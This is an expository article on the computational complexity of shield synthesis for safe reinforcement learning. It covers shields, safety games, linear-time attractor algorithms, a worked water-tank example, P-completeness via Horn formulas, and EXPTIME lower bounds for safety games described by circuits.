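# Computational complexity of reactive synthesis and safety games: what limits shield synthesis

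## What is a shield, and how is the difficulty of computing one measured?

A shield is a runtime component that sits between a learning agent and the system it controls, and blocks any action after which the system could be forced into an unsafe state. The agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Such an agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it. Engineers can penalise harmful actions, but a penalty only makes an action less attractive, and Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a trained agent may choose a harmful action.

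Computing a shield is a problem in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from a statement of what they have to do. The standard method models the situation as a safety game, in which two players move on a graph of states. The system tries to stay out of a set of unsafe states forever, and the environment tries to force it in. The states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, form the winning region, and the shield keeps the play inside that region. Most of the computation goes into finding the region beforehand. Theorems, some of them decades older than shields, establish how much computation this requires.

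### Where the shield sits

In each step of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues add a shield to this loop at one of two points. Their preemptive shield acts before the agent, reading the current observation and giving the agent a list of all safe actions to choose from. Their post-posed shield acts after the agent, passing safe actions on unchanged and replacing unsafe ones with safe ones.

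The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield matters mostly for learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have variants that accept a list of forbidden actions, so a preemptive shield works with them directly. It can be hard to combine with other algorithms. A post-posed shield works with any agent, including one that no longer learns, but it obscures how the agent's actions relate to rewards. For example, if the agent proposes to close a valve and the shield opens it instead, the resulting reward comes from opening the valve, not closing it. Alshiekh and colleagues allow either punishing the rejected proposal or crediting it with the reward that the substitute earned. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

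The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield hardly affects how much computation synthesis takes, because both need the winning region W, and computing W is the hard part. Let δ(g, l, a) be the state that follows state g when the environment shows observation l and the agent takes action a. The preemptive shield outputs every action a for which δ(g, l, a) lies in W. The post-posed shield checks whether the agent's proposed action meets this condition and, if it doesn't, substitutes some fixed action that does.

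### What the designer supplies and what the shield guarantees

The designer must supply a safety requirement and a model of the environment. A safety requirement is one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Examples are "the tank never overflows" and "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds". "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety requirement, because no finite delay violates it. The model describes how the environment may respond to actions. It can be much coarser than reality, as long as it includes every behaviour that can really occur, and it can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest omitting the temperature and the destination.

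Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their running example. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, but the shield does not need this information. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would bring the level to 100. Near the bottom, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a valve that closes stays closed for three seconds and up to 3 litres can run out in that time.

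Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. It is correct because, from any state in W and whatever the environment shows next, at least one action leads back into W, so the shield always has a safe action to allow. It interferes as little as possible because it blocks only actions that lead out of W. After such an action, the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps, using only behaviour that the model permits. One can therefore construct a random environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which a violation has a positive probability however the agent acts afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would be unsafe in that environment. A shield with this second property is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every action from which safety can still be guaranteed.

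Both proofs assume that the starting state lies in W. If it does not, no shield exists, and the designer has to weaken the requirement. The proofs also assume that the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system wins automatically as soon as the environment does something that the model excludes, so the shield guarantees nothing in that case. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that can ensure that the drone never reaches a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the obstacle.

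### From Church's problem to shields

The underlying question goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, who asked in 1957 whether a circuit can be constructed automatically from a logical specification of how its outputs should respond to its inputs. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, recounts what followed. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game between the circuit and its environment. But their specifications used a very expressive logic, and the running time outgrew every fixed tower of exponentials. Larry Stockmeyer, in his 1974 thesis, called the search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed". Amir Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements on infinite behaviours with operators such as "always", "next" and "until", made the problem far easier to compute, but Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis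 from LTL still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, credits Rosner with insisting in 1988 that a controller must meet its specification against every possible environment, including hostile ones. Practical tools came much later, and their first competition, in 2014, used roughly 500 benchmark problems. The shield dates from the following year, when Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed attaching a small corrective circuit to a hardware design too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller that may be arbitrarily intricate but must never show green to both roads. The shield was meant to reduce the computation needed, because synthesis has to deal with only a handful of critical properties and can ignore the design itself. Alshiekh and colleagues later applied shields to learning agents.

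### One shield problem, three inputs

There are at least three ways to write down the water-tank problem for a computer, and they differ enormously in length.

An explicit game lists every state and every move. For the tank, it has 602 states after Alshiekh and colleagues merge all failures into one state and all departures from the model into another. An algorithm that works backwards from the unsafe states finds the winning region in time linear in the size of the game graph.

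One can instead declare variables and supply a circuit that computes their next values from the current values, the action and the flow of water. Seven bits hold the water level, one holds the position of the valve and two count the seconds since the last switch. These ten bits have 1,024 combinations, enough for the 602 states. A game described this way is called succinct. Its description hardly grows when the tank's capacity doubles, because the level needs only one more bit, while the explicit graph roughly doubles in size. In general, n Boolean variables describe up to 2^n states.

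One can also write the requirement as a formula. In LTL, the requirement on the tank is a conjunction of four short clauses. One of them is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), where G stands for "always" and X for "in the next step". It means that whenever the valve is open and then closes, it stays closed for two further seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the behaviour of the water in a separate model. To make the formula the whole input, one would add that behaviour as an assumption, in the form "if the water behaves like this, then the valve must behave like that". A program must turn the formula into a graph before it can solve a game, and for LTL in general the size of the graph can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

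Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so a complexity result depends on the input format. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with factoring. Finding the factors of a number x by trying every smaller number takes about x divisions, but the input is only the numeral for x, and a binary numeral of 60 digits already denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Similarly, a circuit with 60 state variables can describe a game with 2^60 states. The backward algorithm runs in linear time if the input is the graph and in exponential time if the input is the circuit, although the computer performs the same steps on the same states. The claims that shields take linear, exponential and doubly exponential time can therefore all be true, because each refers to a different kind of input.

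### Classes, reductions and completeness

Complexity theorists mostly classify yes-or-no questions. For shields, the question is whether a controller that meets the requirement exists, which is called realizability. Computing a shield is at least as hard as answering this question, because a program that either outputs a shield or reports failure also answers it.

The running time of a program on inputs of length n is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that length. Rao (2024) writes DTIME(t(n)) for the set of problems that some program solves in time O(t(n)), meaning at most a constant times t(n) (*Complexity classes, Hierarchy Theorems*). In the following table, c stands for any constant.

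| Class | Resources for inputs of length n | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| P | time n^c | Does the system win this safety game, listed as a graph? |
| NP | time n^c to check a proposed solution | Can some choice of values make this Boolean formula true? |
| PSPACE | memory n^c, no limit on time | Is this Boolean formula with nested "for all" and "there is" true? |
| EXPTIME | time 2^(n^c) | Does the system win this safety game, described by a circuit? |
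| 2EXPTIME | time 2^(2^(n^c)) | Does a controller exist for this LTL formula? |

Each class contains the ones above it. For example, PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with s cells of memory has only about 2^s configurations, up to a constant in the exponent, and it runs forever if it repeats one, so any machine that halts does so within that many steps. The time bounds are far apart even for small n. At n = 10, 2^n is 1,024, and 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

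A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast program for Y then yields a fast program for X, which translates the instance and runs the program for Y on the result. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A complete problem is therefore as difficult as any in its class. Deciding the winner of a safety game given by a circuit is complete for EXPTIME, and Finkbeiner states that LTL realizability is complete for 2EXPTIME.

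### What can be proved outright

Completeness alone does not show that a problem is hard, because every problem in the class might be easy. The time hierarchy theorem, which Arora and Barak (*Diagonalization*, 2006) credit to Hartmanis and Stearns, rules this out for the exponential classes. The theorem applies to time bounds r and t that a machine can compute within the time they allow. If r(n) · log r(n) grows strictly more slowly than t(n), then some problem is solvable in time O(t(n)) but not in time O(r(n)).

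Rao proves it by constructing a problem on which every faster program fails. A program is text, so it can take its own text as input. To compute the function f on a program text α, one simulates α on input α for t(|α|) steps, where |α| is the length of the text. The value f(α) is 1 if the run ends in that time with output 0, and 0 otherwise. Computing f takes time O(t(n)), since it needs only the simulation and a step counter.

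Suppose a program β computes f in time O(r(n)). Simulating T steps of β takes at most C · T · log T steps, where the constant C depends on β but not on the input. Simulating a full run of β therefore takes on the order of r(n) · log r(n) steps, which is less than t(n) for long enough inputs. Padding β with useless lines gives a program β′ whose text is long enough. The simulation of β′ on its own text then finishes in time, so f is 1 on that text if β′ outputs 0, and 0 if β′ outputs 1. β′ therefore gives the wrong answer on its own text. Since β′ computes the same function as β, β does not compute f. The method is called diagonalisation because, in a table with programs as rows and their texts as columns, f reverses the entries on the diagonal.

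To apply this to shields, take r(n) = 2^n and t(n) = 4^n. Since n · 2^n grows more slowly than 4^n, there is a problem L that some program solves in time O(4^n) and none solves in time O(2^n). L is therefore in EXPTIME, but not in P, because 2^n eventually overtakes every polynomial. Now let Y be any EXPTIME-complete problem. L reduces to Y in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Y would also give one for L. Since L has no such algorithm, neither does Y. This lower bound is unconditional because the proof relies on no conjecture, and it holds whether or not P equals NP.

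The same reasoning, applied one exponential higher, separates EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME, and LTL realizability has no exponential-time algorithm. EXPTIME-completeness alone gives only a lower bound of the form 2^(n^ε) for some ε > 0, which may be well below 2^n, because a reduction may stretch an input of length n to length n^k.

Hardness for NP or PSPACE supports a weaker, conditional conclusion. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial algorithm if P differs from NP, but if P equals NP, every NP-complete problem has one. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. The hierarchy theorem does not separate P from PSPACE because it compares more time with less time, not time with memory. Since P differs from EXPTIME, at least one of the inclusions in the chain from P through NP and PSPACE to EXPTIME must be strict, but no proof shows which. Diagonalisation alone cannot settle P versus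 NP. As Arora and Barak explain, diagonalisation arguments still work if every machine can call the same extra subroutine in a single step, and Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one subroutine that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ. The question remained open in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics, and expected P and NP to differ but no proof of it within a lifetime.

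### Growth in the worst case

Even an unconditional lower bound does not rule out a tool that handles every shield problem engineers have posed so far. Running time is defined as the maximum over all inputs of a given length, so the bound guarantees that every program has difficult instances at arbitrarily large sizes, but not that anyone will ever want to solve them. Fortnow similarly remarks that P and NP may well differ while existing solvers cope with the formulas people care about. The bound also does not apply to any single size, because one could in principle store all the answers for tanks with ten state variables, or forty, in a table.

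Upper bounds can make a problem look easier than it is, because even a linear-time algorithm may be impractical when the graph does not fit into memory. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current shielding methods can handle environments with up to billions of states. An environment reaches that size with little more than thirty Boolean variables if every combination of their values can occur.

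## How is a safety game solved in time linear in its graph?

A safety game consists of a finite set V of states, a set E of edges between them and a set U of unsafe states. Each state belongs either to the system or to the environment. A play starts in some state. At each step, the owner of the current state picks one of its outgoing edges, and the play moves to the state at the other end. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so every play goes on forever. The system wins if the play never enters U. Both players know the graph and always see the current state.

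The shield games of Alshiekh and colleagues take this form once we split each time step into the environment's observation l and the system's action. The graph then has one environment state for each game state g and one system state for each pair (g, l). With |G| game states, |L| observations and |A| actions, it has |G| · (1 + |L|) states and |G| · |L| · (1 + |A|) edges.

A state must also record whatever part of the past the requirement refers to, such as the seconds since the valve last switched in the water-tank game. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) work out what to record for limits on speed, acceleration and higher rates of change. A limit on the k-th rate of change concerns k + 1 consecutive positions, and it becomes an ordinary safety requirement if each sequence of k + 1 positions is a state. They show that sequences of k positions are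 enough, because the candidate next position supplies the last one, and that a shield cannot in general do with fewer. For a car with 100 possible positions and a limit on acceleration (k = 2), this reduces the number of sequences from a million to 10,000.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The algorithm starts with U and keeps adding states from which the environment can force the play into the states collected so far. An environment state joins if at least one of its edges leads into the collection, because the environment can take that edge. A system state joins only if all of its edges lead there. In symbols, A₀ = U, and Aᵢ₊₁ contains Aᵢ together with

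- every environment state that has some successor in Aᵢ, and
- every system state whose successors all lie in Aᵢ.

These sets can only grow, so they stop changing after fewer than |V| rounds. The final set A is the environment's attractor to U, and the remaining states W = V \ A form the winning region.

A program that recomputes every round from scratch may scan all edges up to |V| times. To avoid this, one gives each system state v a counter c(v) for the moves that are not yet known to be bad:

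1. Set c(v) to the number of outgoing edges of v, for every system state v, and list the incoming edges of every state.
2. Mark all unsafe states and put them in a queue.
3. Take a state u from the queue and go through its incoming edges. For an edge from v to u, do nothing if v already has a mark. If v belongs to the environment, mark v and put it in the queue. If v belongs to the system, lower c(v) by one, and if c(v) is now 0, mark v and put it in the queue.
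4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty. The marked states are A.

The program marks a state when adding it to the queue, so each state enters at most once. It looks at the edge from v to u only when it takes u from the queue, so it looks at each edge at most once and does a fixed amount of work there. Setting up the counters and lists takes one pass over the graph. The total time is O(|V| + |E|), which is O(|E|) because every state has an outgoing edge. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Games on Graphs* that this bound treats lowering a counter as a single step. On a Turing machine, which handles numbers digit by digit, the time grows by a factor of about log |V|.

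Reasoning backwards from the end of a game goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1913. Bertrand and colleagues find it hard to credit any one person with the linear-time version, because the problem arose naturally in several fields. Beeri and Bernstein described it in 1979 as an inference algorithm for databases, and Arnold and Crubillé described it in 1988 as a way to compute fixed points over transition systems.

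### Why the algorithm is correct

Suppose first that the play is in a state of A. Let a state's rank be the round in which it joined the attractor, so unsafe states have rank 0. An environment state of rank above 0 has an edge to a state of lower rank, and the environment takes it. At a system state of rank above 0, every edge leads to a state of lower rank. The rank therefore falls with every move, and a play that starts at rank k reaches U after at most k moves.

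Now suppose the play is in W. If the environment owns the current state, none of its edges leads into A, because one such edge would have put the state in A. If the system owns the state, at least one edge leads to a state in W, because otherwise the state would also be in A. The system always picks such an edge, so the play never leaves W. Since W contains no unsafe state, the system wins.

So from every state exactly one player can force a win, and that player can choose each move by looking only at the current state. The argument also gives a quick way to check the solver's output. Könighofer and colleagues call the winning region inductive because the system can always stay in it for one more step. A separate program can confirm in one pass over the edges that a set has this property and contains no unsafe states. A set that passes is safe to use even if the solver has a bug, although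 the solver might have left out other states from which the system could have won.

### A small tank, worked through

In a smaller version of the water tank, the level L is a whole number, and the tank is unsafe at L ≤ 0 and at L ≥ C, with C = 8 to begin with. In each step the system sets the valve, which adds 2 to the level if open and nothing if closed. The environment then removes 0 or 1, so the level rises by 1 or 2 if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed. Whenever the system changes the valve, it must keep the new position for one further step. The valve is locked before that step and free at all other times.

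The system has 7 · 2 · 2 = 28 safe states, one for each combination of 7 safe levels, 2 valve positions and whether the valve is locked or free. It has two moves when the valve is free and one when it is locked, which makes 42 moves. Each move leads to an environment state, which records the old level and the new valve setting. There are also 28 environment states, each with two moves. A single unsafe state represents all levels outside the safe range.

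Six environment states have a move to the unsafe state: those with the valve open at level 6 or 7 and those with the valve closed at level 1, each in a locked and a free variant. Nine system states lead to these six, and each of the nine counters falls by one. For three system states this was the only move, so they are lost:

- open and locked at level 6, where the level may rise to 8,
- open and locked at level 7, where it rises to at least 8,
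- closed and locked at level 1, where it may fall to 0.

The algorithm works back from these three and marks three more environment states, which arise when the system opens the valve at level 4 or 5 or closes it at level 2. Each system state before them has another move left, so the queue is now empty. The winning region contains 25 of the 28 system states.

The shield allows the moves that stay in this region. The system has no choice when the valve is locked. When the valve is free, the shield allows the following moves.

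| Level | If the valve is open | If the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep it open | open it |
| 2 | keep it open | either |
| 3 | either | either |
| 4 or 5 | either | keep it closed |
| 6 or 7 | close it | keep it closed |

Opening the valve at level 4 can cause an overflow two steps later. The level is at most 6 after the first step, but the valve is then locked open, and the next step may bring the level to 8. The shield therefore has to intervene at level 4. A filter that looked only one step ahead would allow the valve to open there and might have no safe move at level 6.

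A smaller tank can make the problem unsolvable. With C = 6 there are 20 safe system states, and again only three are lost. With C = 5 there are 16, and the attractor contains all of them. The environment can force a violation within one step from three states, within two steps from one more, within three from another two, within four from another three and within five from the remaining seven. For example, if the valve is closed and free at level 4, opening it would cause an overflow at once, so the system waits and the environment drains the tank to 3. Opening the valve there may bring the level to 5. If the system waits again and the level falls to 2, opening may bring it to 4 with the valve locked open, and the tank overflows in the next step. At level 1, waiting may empty the tank, while opening may bring the level to 3 and then to 5. No shield exists for this tank unless the designer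 drops the rule about keeping the valve position. The system could then open the valve at level 1 and close it at levels 3 and 4.

### Why safety has a single most permissive shield

The tank's shield blocks nine moves at free states, and no shield could block fewer, even one that uses more of the play's history. Cano and colleagues make this precise by letting a strategy assign a set of permitted moves to every history of the play. The strategy is winning if it always permits at least one move and permits only safe plays. It is maximally permissive if it permits every play that any winning strategy permits.

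Once a move leaves W, the environment can force a violation, so every winning strategy permits only moves that stay in W. The strategy that permits all such moves is itself winning, so it is maximally permissive. Any two maximally permissive strategies permit the same plays, because each must permit all the plays of the other. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove this result in *Permissive strategies* and note that the strategy needs no memory. Computing the strategy takes little more time than computing W, since one more pass over the edges finds those that leave W. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, give a time bound of O(|E|) for the whole computation.

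The designer of a post-posed shield also chooses which safe action replaces a rejected one. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that the shield interferes as little as possible no matter which winning strategy supplies the replacements, so the designer can choose them for other reasons, such as keeping them close to what the agent proposed.

"Eventually" goals have no maximally permissive strategy in general. Suppose the system owns a state a, where it can wait or move to a state b, and its goal is to reach b eventually. For every number n, the strategy "wait at most n times, then move to b" is winning. A strategy that permits everything these strategies permit must always permit waiting in a, so it also permits waiting forever, which never reaches b.

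Bernet and colleagues show that this difficulty affects almost every objective beyond safety. Suppose some infinite path inside the winning region loses. For every finite beginning of that path, some winning strategy follows it to its end and only then pursues the goal. A maximally permissive strategy would have to permit all of these beginnings, and therefore the losing path as well. So such a strategy can exist only if every infinite path inside the winning region wins, in which case the system only has to stay in the region, as in a safety game. Safety games avoid the difficulty because every violation shows up after finitely many steps, so a play whose finite beginnings are all safe is itself safe.

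A designer can often replace "eventually" with a deadline. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, argue that many applications need one anyway, because it is often not enough to know that something good will happen without knowing by when. "Reach b within k steps" is a safety requirement if the state includes a counter up to k. Each k then has its own maximally permissive shield. A later deadline permits more, and there is no latest deadline, so none of these shields is the most permissive overall. For goals such as "infinitely often", Anand and colleagues combine the ban on leaving the winning region with extra conditions that force progress.

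### Horn formulas and the limits of parallel computing

No algorithm can improve on the linear time bound by more than a constant factor, because in some games it has to read every edge. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture. Suppose the environment owns every state and can get from the start to every state except the unsafe one. If a program declares the start safe without checking where some edge leads, it will give the same answer when that edge is redirected to the unsafe state, and the answer will then be wrong.

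A different question is whether many processors could share the work. The answer comes from logic, by way of a translation that turns the game into a formula. Let the variable xᵥ mean "state v is lost", and write down four kinds of clause:

- xᵤ, for every unsafe state u,
- xᵤ → xᵥ, for every edge from an environment state v to a state u,
- (xᵤ₁ ∧ … ∧ xᵤₖ) → xᵥ, for every system state v with successors u₁, …, uₖ,
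- ¬xₛ, for the starting state s.

These are Horn clauses, meaning each has at most one unnegated variable when written as a disjunction. To test whether they can all be true together, one sets a variable to true only when a clause forces it. The first three kinds of clause force exactly the variables of the states in the attractor, so the formula is satisfiable if and only if s lies in W. The formula is about as long as the list of edges. The usual linear-time method for Horn formulas counts the premises still missing from each clause, and these counts serve the same purpose as the counters c(v). Zhu and colleagues use a similar translation, in which variables stand for winning instead of losing, and read the system's strategy off the satisfying assignment.

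Horn formulas can also be translated into safety games. Each variable becomes an environment state with an edge to every clause that concludes it, and each clause becomes a system state with an edge to each of its premises. A clause without premises becomes an unsafe state, and a variable that no clause concludes gets an edge to itself. Clauses that conclude a contradiction are treated as concluding one extra variable, "false". The environment can force the play from "false" into an unsafe state exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Solving a safety game given as an explicit graph and deciding whether a Horn formula is satisfiable are therefore equally hard.

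Horn satisfiability is complete for P, a result that Lopez (2019) sets as an exercise in *Advanced Complexity*. Reductions must be stricter here than for larger classes, because a polynomial-time translation could solve any problem in P itself and output an instance with the right answer. The translation is therefore allowed only a logarithmic amount of working memory. Both translations above meet this limit, so solving an explicit game is also P-complete. *A Compendium of Problems Complete for P* lists this problem in another form, as the Alternating Graph Accessibility Problem.

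NC is the subclass of P containing the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time (log n)^c for some constant c. If one P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be, which most theorists doubt. Safety games are P-complete, so they probably can't be solved this fast in parallel. Unlike the bound on reading the edges, this limit is conditional. It comes from having two players. If the environment owned all the states, solving the game would only require checking whether a path leads from the start to an unsafe state, and that problem is in NC.

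Extra processors can still help, because all the states that join the attractor in one round can be processed at the same time. The time then depends on the number of rounds. The tank needs three rounds at every capacity from 6 upwards, but a game where danger spreads back along a chain of a million states needs a million. If P differs from NC, no other method reduces the time to a power of log n for all games.

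For shields, the number of edges is usually a more serious obstacle than the number of rounds. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the Horn method beat two general LTL synthesis tools on small formulas but became infeasible on larger ones, because the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of input and output variables.

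## Why does describing the system by variables make the game exponentially hard?

The small tank in the previous section has 28 safe system states. Suppose a plant has several such tanks and one shield has to monitor them all. A joint state lists the state of every tank, so k tanks have 28^k joint states, which is 784 for two tanks, 17,210,368 for five and about 3 × 10^14 for ten. The moves multiply in the same way. One tank has 42 system moves and 56 environment moves, so five tanks have about 680 million joint moves and ten have about 3 × 10^17. A program that handles a billion moves per second solves the game for five tanks in under a second and for ten tanks in about ten years.

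The description in variables grows far more slowly than the number of states. One tank needs five bits (three for the level, one for the valve and one for the lock), so ten tanks need fifty bits and ten copies of the same small circuit. Each further Boolean variable can double the number of states, which is known as state explosion. Problems other than shield synthesis also face it. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) lists synthesis from temporal logic and multiprocessor scheduling among the problems whose games are at least exponentially larger than their inputs.

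Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, encountered this exponential growth with only three cars. The cars drive in a row, agents control the rear two, and the shield must keep both gaps above 0 and below 200 metres. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. They then lowered the limit to 50 metres, which leaves about a sixteenth of the combinations of two gaps, and the computation took 78 minutes.

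### Why counting states proves nothing

These figures show that one algorithm is slow. Another might find the winning region without visiting every state, and such an algorithm exists for the ten tanks. If the valves work independently, the system can keep the plant safe exactly when it can keep each tank safe. The joint winning region then has 25^10 states, but a list of 25 single-tank states describes it, and a program can find that list by solving one game with 28 states.

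The shortcut fails when the tanks depend on each other. Suppose two tanks share a pump, so that only one valve can be open at a time, and both tanks are at level 1 with their valves closed and free. The system can save either tank by opening its valve, but the environment then drains the other. The joint state is lost even though each tank on its own is in its winning region.

A better shortcut might also handle shared pumps. Testing shortcuts one at a time can't rule this out, so a lower bound needs an argument that covers every possible algorithm. The usual argument is that a small circuit can define a game whose winner depends on the result of an exponentially long computation. A program that solves all such games can therefore answer any question answerable in exponential time, and by the time hierarchy theorem, some of these questions have no fast algorithm.

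### The game that a circuit defines

*AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) defines succinct safety games in a way that suits both proofs and software. The input is a circuit with three groups of Boolean variables. The latches store the current state, the environment sets the uncontrollable inputs, and the system sets the controllable ones. The circuit computes each latch's next value from all three groups. One latch, called BAD, turns on when an error occurs and stays on. In each round, the environment chooses its inputs u, the system sees them and responds with c, and the circuit produces the next state δ(q, u, c) from the current state q.

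One backward step of the attractor computation then takes a set S of lost states and finds

UPRE(S) = { q : there is a u such that for every c, δ(q, u, c) lies in S }.

A state is in UPRE(S) if the environment can choose an input such that every system response leads into S. The algorithm starts with S as the set of states in which BAD is on, then repeatedly adds UPRE(S) to S until S stops changing.

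A circuit description of length n mentions at most n variables, so there are at most 2^n combinations of state and inputs. A program can evaluate the circuit once for each combination, write down the explicit game and solve it in time linear in its size. This takes at most 2^n times a polynomial in n, so the problem is in EXPTIME.

### Machines with two kinds of choice

The proof of the lower bound uses a kind of Turing machine that is itself a game. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. Its head is at one cell, and the machine is in one of finitely many control states. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol there, moves the head by one cell and changes its control state. A configuration consists of the tape contents, the head position and the control state.

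A deterministic machine has only one possible next configuration. A nondeterministic machine may have several, and it accepts its input if some sequence of choices leads to an accepting configuration. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) extends nondeterministic machines to alternating machines, in which each control state that offers a choice is either existential or universal. An existential configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of its successors does, and a universal configuration if all of them do. The machine accepts its input if the starting configuration leads to acceptance.

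These are the rules of the attractor if accepting configurations are the unsafe states, the environment moves in existential configurations, and the system moves in universal ones. Chandra and colleagues count a configuration as accepted only if applying the rules finitely many times establishes that it is. A run that goes on forever without accepting therefore counts against acceptance, just as the system wins a play that never reaches an unsafe state.

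Chandra and colleagues prove that alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. Half of the proof applies the attractor algorithm to the machine's configurations. A machine with s cells of memory has at most b^s configurations for some constant b, so an ordinary program can list them all, mark the accepting ones and apply the two rules until nothing changes, in time exponential in s.

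### An exponential computation in polynomial memory

The converse is more surprising, because an alternating machine with a few hundred bits of memory has to determine the result of a deterministic computation that takes 2^60 steps and can fill about 2^60 cells.

A table can represent the computation, with one row per step and one column per cell. Each row also includes the control state as an extra symbol, just to the left of the cell under the head. Each entry then depends on only four entries in the previous row: the one in the same column, the one to its left, and the two to its right.

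Two players now argue about this table. The claimant tries to show that the computation accepts by asserting that the accepting control state appears in row t, column j. The claimant then states the contents of the four entries in row t − 1 that determine this one. If the machine's rules produce a different entry from those four, the claimant loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks one of the four, and the claimant has to support it in the same way. After t rounds they reach row 0, which contains the original input, and check the last claim against it.

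If the computation accepts, the claimant can win by telling the truth in every round. If it does not, the opening claim is false. Four true supporting entries would make the entry below them true, so whenever a claim is false, at least one of its four supporting entries is also false, and the challenger picks that one. The disputed claim therefore stays false up to row 0, where the claimant loses.

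The players need only the current claim (a row number, a column number and a symbol) and the four entries in its support, not the whole table. For a computation of 2^60 steps, each number has about 60 bits. An alternating machine plays both parts by making the claimant's choices existential and the challenger's universal. Chandra and colleagues first convert the original computation to a machine with a single tape, which can square the running time and so double the length of the two numbers. The memory still grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so it is polynomial if the running time is at most 2^(n^c).

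### From the machine to a circuit

Every problem in EXPTIME can be solved by an alternating machine M with polynomial memory. Given an input x on which M uses s cells, we build a succinct safety game as follows.

1. Give every cell of the tape a fixed number b of latches. They store the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the control state as well. A configuration then takes b · s bits, where b depends on M but not on x.
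2. Arrange that M never has more than two successors to choose from, by splitting larger choices into several steps. In each round the environment supplies one bit u and the system one bit c. In an existential configuration the circuit follows u and ignores c. In a universal configuration it follows c and ignores u.
3. Let the circuit turn on BAD when M reaches an accepting control state. If M rejects, the circuit repeats the same configuration forever, which is safe.
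4. Compute the next content of each cell from the cell itself, its two neighbours, u and c. These are 3b + 2 bits, however long the tape is, so a block of gates of fixed size is enough. The whole circuit consists of s such blocks, some gates that detect acceptance, and one extra latch that makes the circuit load x in the first round.

The number of gates is proportional to s, so it is polynomial in the length of x. A simple program can write down the circuit without running M. The environment can force an error in this game exactly when M accepts x.

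Asking whether the system wins reverses the answer. The problem is just as hard, because a deterministic program can swap yes and no, so the complement of every problem in EXPTIME is also in EXPTIME. Every problem in EXPTIME therefore reduces to succinct safety games. Since these games can also be solved in exponential time, they are EXPTIME-complete, which Brenguier and colleagues cite as a known result.

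One can also build the argument about the table directly into a circuit, without the machine M, with the environment as claimant and the system as challenger. In that game, a shield would have to identify the false entry among the four in each round. This requires correct information about a computation that may run for 2^60 steps, which the circuit does not provide.

### The lower bound, stated exactly

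By the time hierarchy theorem, some problem L can be solved in O(4^m) time on inputs of length m, but not in O(2^m) time. The reduction turns an input of length m into a circuit description of length at most m^k, for some constant k and all large enough m. Suppose that, for some positive ε smaller than 1/k, an algorithm solved all but finitely many succinct safety games within 2^(n^ε) steps, where n is the length of the game's description. We could then solve L by applying the reduction and running this algorithm on the result, with a small table for the exceptions. This would take at most about 2^(m^(kε)) steps. Since kε is less than 1, this is eventually less than 2^m, which contradicts the choice of L.

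So there is an ε > 0 such that every algorithm for succinct safety games needs more than 2^(n^ε) steps on infinitely many inputs.

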